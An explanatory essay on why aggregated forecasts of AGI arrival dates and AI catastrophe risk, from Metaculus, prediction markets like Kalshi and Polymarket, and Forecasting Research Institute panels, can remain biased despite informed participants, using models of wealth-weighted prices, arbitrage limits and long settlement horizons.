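# Why crowd forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk can stay biased when some participants are well informed

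## Where the numbers on AI timelines and risk come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Specialists disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and by a factor of a hundred or more about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Public discussion therefore leans on crowd forecasts, which aggregate many people's judgments into a single date or percentage. The aggregate may be a market price, a median (the middle answer when all the answers are ranked) or a weighted average. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, the forecasting site Metaculus counts its question about the arrival of AGI among its most cited. It also gives the usual argument for crowd forecasts, that combining many perspectives offsets the biases of individuals.

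### Markets, forecasting sites and panels

A prediction market sells contracts on events. A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO contract does the opposite. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026), an overview of the industry, gives the standard reading of the price as a probability. If YES on a candidate trades at 75 cents, the implied chance that the candidate wins is 75%.

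Suppose a trader believes that the event has probability *p*, and YES costs *q* dollars. Buying YES gains 1 − *q* with probability *p* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected profit is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to *p* − *q*. Traders therefore expect to profit from YES if their probability is above the price, and from NO if it is below. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so it is a kind of middle of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each trader stakes.

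Actual markets have slightly different prices for buying and selling. In early November 2026, before the AI company Anthropic listed its shares, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* could buy YES on a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents, or NO for 37.3 cents. Buying both cost $1.056 and would pay exactly $1. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, and the displayed probability, 65.5%, was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. A trader whose estimate was between those two figures had nothing to gain from trading at those prices.

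Two companies dominate real-money prediction markets. Kalshi is a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and it settles in dollars. Polymarket settles its contracts on a blockchain, and its main exchange is offshore. A third platform, Manifold, uses play money. Lux and Sapozhnikov put total volume at nearly $64 billion in 2025, but sports account for an estimated 90% of trading, and contracts on AGI attract very little money. They also find that prediction markets do best with many participants, short or medium horizons and clearly defined outcomes. Questions about AGI tend to lack all three.

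Metaculus forecasters state probabilities rather than buying anything, and the site scores them once the answer is known. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible years, and the headline date is the point at which the combined distribution reaches 50%. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site calculates its "Community Prediction" from each person's latest forecast. It numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest, gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e* raised to the square root of *n*, and takes the weighted median. The site excludes bots' forecasts by default.

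With 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on the main AGI question, the latest 44 carry about 40% of the total weight. This keeps the figure up to date, but it also gives a small fraction of the forecasters much of the influence over the current date. To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. This rule has little effect on the AGI question, because Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so a tenth of its lifetime is about 18 years.

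The remaining source is panels, where an organization chooses whom to ask and usually reports the median answer of each group, counting each person's answer equally. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has run two that are often cited in arguments about AI. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and had them argue in teams before giving final answers that October. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the institute's current standing panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. Superforecasters answer the same questions, and the institute compares the experts' answers with those of the general public.

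### What the latest dates refer to

Metaculus runs two questions on when general AI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier bar. People usually quote the forecast for the harder question as "the Metaculus date for AGI". In July 2026, the median was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. The newest reading for the harder question, from November 2026 or the first days of December, is April 15, 2030.

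LEAP's dates are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money version of the harder Metaculus question, uses the same criteria word for word and shows an expected year of 2036.

| Source | Date of reading | What has to happen | Central date | Middle half of the distribution |
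|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language-comprehension test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a classic video game | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2026 or later | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, shows expertise in many fields, writes code and controls a robot that assembles a model car | April 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (July reading) |
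| Manifold, general AI | Undated | Same as the row above | 2036 (a mean) | Not shown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as the row above | 2047, if before 2100 | Not shown |

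Some of the twenty-year gap between the April 2030 and 2050 forecasts comes from differences in the questions, not in who answers them. The two Metaculus questions draw similar numbers of forecasters from the same community, yet their medians were three years apart in July, presumably because the tests differ. LEAP's test is easier in that it doesn't require a robot, but it requires superiority in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, in a product that customers can buy at a tolerable price. A system could pass the Metaculus tests and still fail LEAP's because it falls short in a few occupations or costs too much.

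The LEAP question is also unusual in asking panelists to estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen. Agreement may lag behind the event, so a forecaster who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one they expect for AGI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects on related grounds to treating a forecast of what panelists will think as a probability of the event itself.

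Quotations of the LEAP forecast tend to drop the condition "if before 2100". The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by then. Combined with the dates, this implies a chance of about 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and about 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%). Without the condition, LEAP's experts therefore reach even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since a product of two medians need not match any one expert's view, but it widens the gap with Metaculus, whose question runs to the end of 2199 and has no such condition.

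Forecasts that use the same criteria can still give different dates. The Manifold figure is a mean, and distributions for AGI have a long tail of late dates. In July, the Metaculus median was less than three years after the lower quartile but almost six years before the upper one. Such a tail makes the mean later than the median. Manifold's version also had only 23 traders, and its figure may be from a different month, so the six-year gap between 2036 and 2030 need not reflect any real disagreement about AI.

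The forecast dates also change over time. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023. The Metaculus median was April 2030 in early 2025, had slipped to June 2033 by late October of that year, and is now April 2030 again. Comparing only the first and last of these three forecasts, made nearly two years apart, would suggest that forecasters had learned nothing in between.

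Risk figures depend even more on the question's wording, though a journalist could call any of the following "the risk from AI". In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' figure for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives 2% with no assumption about speed. A Metaculus forecast from 168 people gave a 1% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI.

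### Bias, noise and calibration

Even when forecasters answer the same question, the accuracy of their combined forecast depends on whether their errors are noise or bias. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and five people put it at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. They miss by 10 points on average, but the mean and median of their answers are both 20%. Their errors are noise, random scatter on both sides of the truth. Now suppose all five have read the same excited newspaper article and each answers 15 points higher: 20%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 50%. The mean and median are now both 35%. This 15-point error is bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average.

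Adding forecasters reduces the error from noise but not the error from shared bias. If forecasters share a bias *b*, and their individual errors scatter independently around it with variance *σ*², then the expected squared error of the mean of *n* forecasts is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. With the numbers above, *b*² is 225 and *σ*² is 130, so five forecasters give an expected squared error of 251, and a thousand give 225.13. The larger crowd's mean varies less, but its expected error is almost as large. Metaculus makes the same qualification when it explains crowd wisdom, saying that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

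Nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event, so bias can only be detected over many questions. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Crowds do well overall on this measure. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled prediction-market contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, and found that events happened about as often as their prices implied. This is the best general evidence in favor of crowd forecasts.

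But that record is an average over everything people bet on, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the same research found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, likewise found that calibration varies with the subject and the time left until the outcome. A good record on football and next month's inflation figure therefore does not guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI.

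Calibration is also especially hard to measure on questions about whether something will happen by a given year. If forecasters correctly give each of a hundred unrelated events a 30% chance of happening by 2040, perhaps six will have happened by 2026. Those six questions settle as YES, but none of the others can settle as NO before 2040. Anyone who scores only the settled questions in 2026 will find that all the events given a 30% chance happened, and may conclude that the crowd's probabilities were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this distortion in Metaculus data from August 2024. Only 35 of 2,018 events had settled before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but they visibly shifted the calibration curve. Forecasts about AI milestones are mostly of this kind, so their early results need to be interpreted carefully.

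### Who counts as informed

In the second group of five, the person who said 20% was right, but the aggregate was still 35%. People who defend crowd forecasts generally expect such participants to move the aggregate toward the truth. Whether they do depends partly on what it means to be better informed.

An informed participant here is someone whose probability rests on relevant evidence or proven forecasting skill, whether that probability is high or low. This definition doesn't assume that informed people expect AGI late, because the evidence doesn't support that assumption. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had. Informed people can also disagree so widely that at least one side must be badly wrong. Forecasting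 Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants who worked through their differences over AI risk. The concerned side, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Suppose the forecaster at 20% knows better than the other four. In a market with YES at 35 cents, NO costs 65 cents and is worth 80 cents on average, so this forecaster expects to make 15 cents on every contract and has a reason to keep buying NO until the price of YES falls. On a panel that reports the median, the same person has one vote in five, and the median stays at 35% whether they answer 20% or 2%. The puzzle is why market prices can also stay wrong when some traders know it, since those traders expect to profit by correcting them.

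## How informed traders correct a price, and how much capital it takes

Defenders of market prices argue that a price can be accurate even if most traders are wrong. Robert Forsythe and three colleagues made this argument in 1992 to explain why the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, produced accurate prices in its 1988 presidential market even though only members of the University of Iowa could trade there. They hypothesized that the average participant makes familiar errors of judgment, while a few active and unbiased "marginal traders" set the price. When enthusiasts bid a contract above what the evidence supports, the marginal traders sell to them until the overpricing is gone.

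### Correction at work

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this hypothesis on Kalshi's election markets in the last month of the 2024 US campaign, grouping users by how often they traded. Casual users tended to bet in line with the politics of their area. The 13% of users who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and bet badly, winning 27.5% of their bets at prices that implied a 44% chance of winning. But they supplied only 0.1% of the volume. The 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of it and paid close to fair prices, winning 50.8% of their bets at prices that implied 51.8%. Among all users with more than 100 trades, weighted by money, neither local politics nor sex nor age predicted which side they took.

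This is good evidence that biased casual traders need not distort a price, but weaker evidence that the heavy traders knew more about the election. Most of the heavy traders' money came from people who held both sides of the same contract and profited from small price differences. Those who mainly took one side still leaned somewhat toward the politics of their area. Kalshi's prices also closely followed those on Polymarket and at bookmakers, so the information in them may have come from those other markets.

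The same research suggests that correction weakens when little money is traded or each trader's stake is capped. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House races drew less than $250,000 in total, and a forecasting model built on polls was more accurate than the market. The model's Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.192, and Kalshi's was 0.241. In the presidential race, PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, while four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. The presidential comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because with a single outcome the score mostly depends on how high a probability each market gave Donald Trump.

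The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea built a model in which distortion can make prices more accurate. One trader wants to push the price toward a target for reasons unrelated to the outcome, for example to make a candidate look strong. The other traders don't know the target, but they know the average of such targets, so they trade in advance to cancel the average push. The unpredictable part of the push remains and makes knowing the truth more profitable, so more traders pay to find out. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people achieve their own goals, cites this result as one of the main reasons to expect markets to correct themselves.

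Suppose it costs $10,000 to research a question properly, and a trader could buy 100,000 contracts at the current price. If the price is 2 cents off, the research earns an expected $2,000, so nobody does it. If noise traders, who trade on enthusiasm, fear or taste, push the price 20 cents off, the research earns an expected $20,000. The noise traders also take the other side of the informed trader's 100,000 contracts.

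Both arguments have demanding assumptions. The marginal-trader hypothesis holds only if unbiased traders have enough money to absorb everything the others want to buy, and the exchange lets them commit that much. Hanson and Oprea's model also requires traders who can anticipate the average distortion, and information that costs less than the profit it brings. That last condition is doubtful for AGI. A trader can commission a private poll before an election, but can't buy comparable information about whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Both arguments also depend on the profit coming soon enough to be worth pursuing, which is a separate problem for questions that take years to settle.

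When these conditions fail, errors can last. *Crowds Believe in You* cites an experiment on the play-money site Manifold in which researchers placed trades at random. The trades moved prices for weeks, more so in markets with fewer traders and less volume. Few traders came to correct the errors in quiet markets, although by Hanson and Oprea's logic the errors should have attracted them.

### How much money moves a price

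How far informed traders can move a price depends on how much they are willing to stake. In the standard model, traders have "log utility", meaning that they value each doubling of their wealth equally, so going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to them as going from $200 to $400. Such traders bet more when they see a larger error in the price, but never so much that one loss could ruin them. Gamblers call this way of sizing bets the Kelly criterion.

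As before, let *p* be a trader's probability for the event and *q* the price of YES. A trader with wealth *w* who buys *x* YES contracts ends with *w* + *x*(1 − *q*) if the event happens and *w* − *xq* if it doesn't. The trader chooses *x* to maximize

*p* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − *q*)) + (1 − *p*) ln(*w* − *xq*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero and rearranging gives

*x* = *w*(*p* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

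A negative *x* means buying NO. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so the values of *x* must add up to zero across all traders. This happens when Σ*w*(*p* − *q*) = 0, and therefore

*q* = Σ*wp* / Σ*w*.

In this model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives a short proof. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) uses the model to show when the price equals the unweighted average.

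Suppose a market contains $1,000. Traders with $900 of it believe that an event has a 30% chance, and informed traders with the other $100 correctly believe that it has a 5% chance. The price is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5, or 27.5 cents, so the informed traders have lowered it by only 2.5 cents. By the formula, they spend $82 of their $100 to do this, buying 113 NO contracts at 72.5 cents each. The other traders need only $31, about 3% of their money, to take the opposite position.

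The error in the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' errors, here 22.5 percentage points. Adding traders with the same mix of money and beliefs would not change it, just as adding forecasters who share a bias doesn't reduce a panel's bias. Crane and Strumpf write that a large market can take the price "precisely to an incorrect probability".

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were answering the economist Charles Manski, who had objected that little theory supported reading prices as average beliefs. In Manski's model, traders have limited budgets and are indifferent to risk. They care only about expected profit, so each stakes everything on whichever side looks underpriced. If a fraction *s* of the money is on YES at price *q*, it buys *s*/*q* YES contracts, and the rest buys (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*) NO contracts. These numbers must match, so *s* = *q*. A price of 27.5 cents then means that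 27.5% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 27.5%, and the price would be the same however far above their estimates were.

The average belief behind such a price could be anywhere from about 7.6% to 47.4%. It would be near 7.6% if everyone on the YES side put the probability barely above 27.5% and everyone on the NO side put it at zero. If the YES side were certain of the event and the NO side put its probability just below the price, the average would be near 47.4%.

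The two models also differ in how much capital it takes to correct an error. In the table, uninformed traders believe the probability is 30%, informed traders believe it is 5%, and the informed traders are right.

| Informed traders' share of the money | Price with log utility | Price in Manski's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5¢ | 30¢ |
| 50% | 17.5¢ | 30¢ |
| 70% | 12.5¢ | 30¢ |
| 80% | 10¢ | 20¢ |
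| 90% | 7.5¢ | 10¢ |
| 96% | 6¢ | 5¢ |

In Manski's model, the informed traders have no effect until they hold more than 70% of the money, because below that level the other traders will buy everything they offer at 30 cents. With log utility, they have some effect from the start, but they still need 96% of the money to bring the price within a cent of the truth, or $21,600 against $900 of uninformed money. In their reply to Manski, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to average beliefs when traders have ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gap grows as beliefs spread out, and beliefs about AGI are unusually spread out. Their reply largely supports treating the price as a summary of what traders think, but it doesn't establish whether the traders with the money are right.

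The informed money can come from many small traders instead of one rich one. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) studies markets where traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Under the most widely used pricing rule, two traders with the same belief move the price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget. Under that rule, a hundred informed people with $216 each would therefore do as well as one with $21,600.

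### Waiting for the winners to get richer

Defenders of markets can fairly reply that traders' shares of wealth change. Informed traders win more often than their opponents, so over time they hold more of the money and their beliefs have more influence on the price.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when traders have log utility, each trader's wealth is multiplied by *p*/*q* if a contract settles as YES and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it settles as NO, where *p* is the trader's probability of YES and *q* is the market price. Traders gain wealth when they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market did, in proportion to how much higher. Bayes' rule would update the probability that each trader is right in the same way, so the market price moves as a single rational forecaster's estimate would, even if no trader ever changes their mind.

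In the example, a NO outcome multiplies the informed traders' wealth by 0.95/0.725, from $100 to $131. The other traders' wealth falls from $900 to $869. If the same people then trade on a similar question, the price is 26.7 cents, so one correct bet has improved the price by less than a cent.

Each NO outcome multiplies the ratio of informed to uninformed wealth by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. The ratio starts at one to nine, so the two sides reach equal wealth after eight NO outcomes in a row. But each settlement has a 5% chance of YES, which makes the chance of at least one YES in eight settlements one in three. A single YES cuts the ratio to a sixth of its previous value, undoing almost six NO outcomes. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.2 per settlement, so reaching equal wealth takes about eleven settlements.

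A football bettor can go through eleven settlements in a weekend. If each question takes four years to settle, eight settlements take 32 years and eleven take 44. After eleven, the price would still be 17.5 cents, more than three times the true probability. Reaching 6 cents would take about 27 settlements, or more than a century.

These figures assume that questions come one after another, nobody changes their beliefs, and no money enters from outside. All three assumptions make correction look slower than it might be. Traders can hold several four-year bets at once, and some will learn from the news long before a contract settles. But simultaneous bets split the same capital, and the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so ten AI questions provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

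Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much worse the market can do than its best trader, but the limit is reassuring only over many questions. They measure accuracy by log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens. Over any sequence of questions, the market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a 10% share, this is 2.3. In the example, the market incurs 0.27 of it the first time the event fails to happen. An excess of 2.3 is trivial over a thousand questions, but over two or three questions about AGI it allows a very large error on every one. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) reaches a similar long-run conclusion about traders with limited budgets. Badly informed traders do limited damage, and informed ones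 eventually earn enough to trade without constraint.

Informed traders correct a price more slowly when they bet cautiously. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends, which Beygelzimer and colleagues show is equivalent to moving one's own belief part of the way toward the market price. If the informed traders in the example bet half the Kelly amount, out of modesty or prudence, while everyone else bets the full amount, the price rises from 27.5 to 28.7 cents. Deferring to the crowd may be sensible for each informed trader, but it makes the market price less accurate.

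### Why informed money runs out

So far we have assumed that informed traders can stake all their capital. Economists who study arbitrage, which is trading against a wrong price for profit, have identified several reasons why these traders commit less, or pull out when the error is largest.

Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another. In practice it takes capital, although textbook arbitrage needs none. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with a contract on German government bonds that trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay another 5,000 marks at once, although the eventual profit is as certain as before. A trader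 without that money must close the position at a loss.

Their main model adds clients. An asset is worth $1, which specialist traders know and everyone else will learn in the third period. Until then, noise traders undervalue it. One unit is for sale, so its price equals the total amount the two groups spend on it.

In the first period, noise traders put in 70 cents and the specialists put in their whole fund of 20 cents, so the price is 90 cents. In the second period, the noise traders become more pessimistic and put in only 60 cents. The price would be 80 cents if the specialists still had 20 cents to invest, but their fund holds the asset, so it loses value as the price falls. The clients can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, and they withdraw money after losses. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, a 10% loss on the investment shrinks the fund by 12%. The fund ends up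 with 16.4 cents, and the price falls to 76.4 cents.

A buyer would earn 11% at a price of 90 cents and 31% at 76.4 cents. Yet at the lower price the specialists hold slightly less of the asset than before, because they had to sell some to repay their clients. The model also implies that traders who anticipate this will keep some cash in reserve at the start if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%, which lowers the first-period price.

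Withdrawals cause little of the damage in this example, although they get most of the attention in discussions of this model. The fund's own losses alone would have lowered the price from 80 to 77.1 cents, and withdrawals account for only the last 0.8 cents. This matters for prediction markets, where many people trade their own money and a buyer who has paid in full for a contract can't be forced to sell by a demand for more money. But someone who has spent everything on NO at 72.5 cents still can't buy more when excitement drives NO down to 55 cents, even though it is then a better bargain.

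Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough new traders with their own money would undo the effect. They argue that few would step in, because arbitrage is specialized and outsiders rarely know enough about a market to enter it with confidence while its experts are losing money. This seems at least as true of markets on AGI as of bond markets.

Noise trader risk, a term from 1990 work by J. Bradford De Long and colleagues, is the risk that noise traders will become more extreme before they become more sensible. It discourages arbitrage even among people who are sure of the asset's value, if they might have to sell early. Someone who buys NO at 72.5 cents and sells at 55 has lost 24%, however the question settles. People who can hold until settlement may ignore this risk, but few can promise to do that when settlement is years away. Opinion about AGI does swing, as the Metaculus median did during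 2025.

*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey, describes a mispricing that left little room for disagreement. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion. That implied value stayed negative for about two months.

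To bet against an overpriced share, a trader must first borrow it, which can be expensive or impossible. This is one of the four obstacles in the survey. Prediction markets largely avoid it, because anyone can bet against an event by buying NO, but traders still face risk, limits on borrowing, and limits on their own capital. The Palm case was also easier than any question about AGI, because traders could calculate the error from two published prices and knew roughly when the mispricing would end.

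Limited stakes can also make prices respond too little to news, as the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed. Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each trader stakes the same fixed sum on the side they prefer, and the price is 50 cents. Then evidence arrives that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a person who was at 50% should now be at 75%. At a price of 75 cents, half of the traders would want YES and half would want NO. But a fixed sum buys three times as many NO contracts at 25 cents as YES contracts at 75 cents, so traders would demand more NO contracts than YES contracts. Demand for the two is equal at about 63 cents, so the price makes only about half of the move that the evidence justifies.

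This error leaves the price too low after news that AGI is closer and too high after news that it is further away. Some of the bias in AI markets is therefore likely to come from stale prices, whichever way the enthusiasts lean.

Exchanges also limit how much each trader can invest. The Iowa markets set the limit at $500, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives PredictIt's limit as $3,500 in 2025, up from $850. If the true probability is 5% and YES trades at 27.5 cents, an $850 stake in NO has an expected profit of $264 before fees, and a $3,500 stake about $1,090. Those profits would hardly justify spending months studying a question. A limit therefore weakens correction both by restricting how much informed traders can invest and by removing the reason to become informed.

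In the 2016 PredictIt data that Crane and Strumpf examined, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%. That gap is much wider than the one Crane and Strumpf inferred for Kalshi's traders, as one would expect if the cap kept profit-seekers from dominating, though only 239 of the 962 PredictIt traders were registered with either party. Limits can't fully explain mispricing. In *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, Stershic and Gujral found that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with Iowa's, even though Iowa's limit was tighter. They discuss PredictIt's fees on profits as well as its limits on contracts.

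Raising the limits is only a partial remedy, because it lets everyone bet more, not only the well informed. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* notes that some newer platforms allow positions in the millions of dollars, and that traders with enough capital can keep a price out of line with the evidence for a meaningful time. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), who studied trading on the exchange Intrade during the 2012 US election, listed unequal budgets and wishful thinking among the reasons the accuracy of prediction markets is "something of a mystery".

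It is also hard to tell whether capital is informed while a question is open. In October 2024, after about $30 million of bets on Trump had moved Polymarket's price, Rajiv Sethi told the *Wall Street Journal* that the cause was probably manipulation. Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

### How much a skilled minority explains

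The best evidence that a minority of traders corrects prices comes from Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain. In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung examined trading there from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, their data covered 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion in volume.

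In a study of 1.72 million accounts, many will make money by luck. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, explains that the researchers therefore compared the directions of each account's trades with what random trades would have produced, and classed a winner as skilled only if chance couldn't explain the gains. About 3.1% of accounts, or some 54,000, qualified. Making money was a poor sign of skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed the test, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

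Of the accounts classified as skilled, 44% qualified again in data that the researchers had not used to select them. That is about fourteen times the 3.1% rate among accounts in general, so the test seems to have detected more than luck, even though more than half of the skilled accounts did not qualify again.

Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, says that skilled traders respond to news immediately and that their bets predict both later prices and final outcomes. The majority of traders generate most of the volume but don't improve accuracy, and the informed minority profits from their losses. This is close to what the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts, and to Hanson and Oprea's account, in which noise traders' losses fund the correction of their own errors.

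Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied a larger set of Polymarket data, with 588 million trades worth $67 billion. They found that the top 1% of users with positive profits took 76.5% of all profits. This concentration does not necessarily mean that a few people know much more than the rest, since it could also arise if a few people bet far more and some of them won.

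Successful users in their data also tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers already posted. Posting offers can be profitable without any opinion about the outcome, so a trader's success doesn't always show that they were well informed. In the market on Anthropic's valuation, a trader who sold one YES and one NO at the prices buyers paid would have made 5.6 cents however the question settled. Gómez-Cram and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting market makers, who post offers for a living, in a separate class of about 0.1% of accounts.

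Akey and colleagues found that users who did well in one month were only modestly more likely to do well in the next, and they warn that even this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. People who lose their first bets often quit, while people who win have more money to continue with, so the accounts that last long enough for researchers to test twice are not a random sample. Crane and Strumpf give the same reason for not treating the higher returns of Kalshi's frequent traders as proof of ability.

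The two Polymarket studies are compatible. One tests whether the direction of trades beats chance, and the other examines how profits are distributed and whether they persist from month to month. Together they make it likely that a skilled minority exists and improves prices, but its size and stability remain uncertain.

It is much less clear that either result applies to a question like the arrival of AGI. Gómez-Cram and colleagues could identify skilled traders only because the markets they studied had settled by the end of 2025. Nobody has a record of being right or wrong about when AGI arrives, so wealth has not begun to move toward the better forecasters. The money in an AGI market comes from salaries, cryptocurrency and bets on other subjects. Its owners may be well informed about AI, but they did not get the money by forecasting AGI correctly.

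Skill at forecasting other subjects, such as elections, probably carries over to AI to some extent. But superforecasters, who have excellent records elsewhere, underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did. A track record on short-term AI questions, such as benchmark scores and release dates, would be more relevant. Such questions settle within months, so betting on them could move money toward people who understand the technology. But the results can't show who is right about the steps that remain between a benchmark score and AGI.

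The ability to anticipate other traders does carry over. Traders can profit from a question that never settles if they sell in time. A trader who thinks AGI by 2030 has a 5% chance, but expects the next major model release to excite everyone else, can buy YES at 27.5 cents and sell it at 35. The trade is skillful and profitable, but the purchase pushes the price further from the trader's own estimate.

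## Questions that take years to settle

In the examples so far, more informed money always moved the price closer to the truth. This may not hold when a contract takes years to pay out. A trader who buys the contract gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere (the opportunity cost), and has no reason to buy it for a smaller profit. A wrong price can therefore last even if every informed trader knows it is wrong and has unlimited money to bet.

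### Prices that nobody has reason to correct

As before, *p* is a trader's probability for the event and *q* is the price of YES. Suppose the contract settles in *T* years, and the trader could earn a return of *r* per year elsewhere. A dollar invested there would grow to *G* = (1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars by settlement.

If the trader cares only about expected profit, YES is worth buying only when its expected payout, *p*, is more than *qG*, which is what the purchase price would have grown to. NO costs 1 − *q* and pays 1 − *p* on average, so it is worth buying only when 1 − *p* is more than (1 − *q*)*G*. The trader therefore buys YES only if

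*q* < *p*/*G*,

and NO only if

*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)/*G*.

At any price between these limits, the trader does better to invest elsewhere.

Suppose informed traders correctly give an event a 5% chance, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and would have to wait four years for the payout. Then *G* is 1.2155, and the limits are 4.1 and 21.8 cents. If YES costs 15 cents, its price is three times its expected payout. But NO then costs 85 cents and is worth 95 cents on average, a gain of 11.8% over four years, or 2.8% a year. The informed traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, so they don't buy NO to correct the price.

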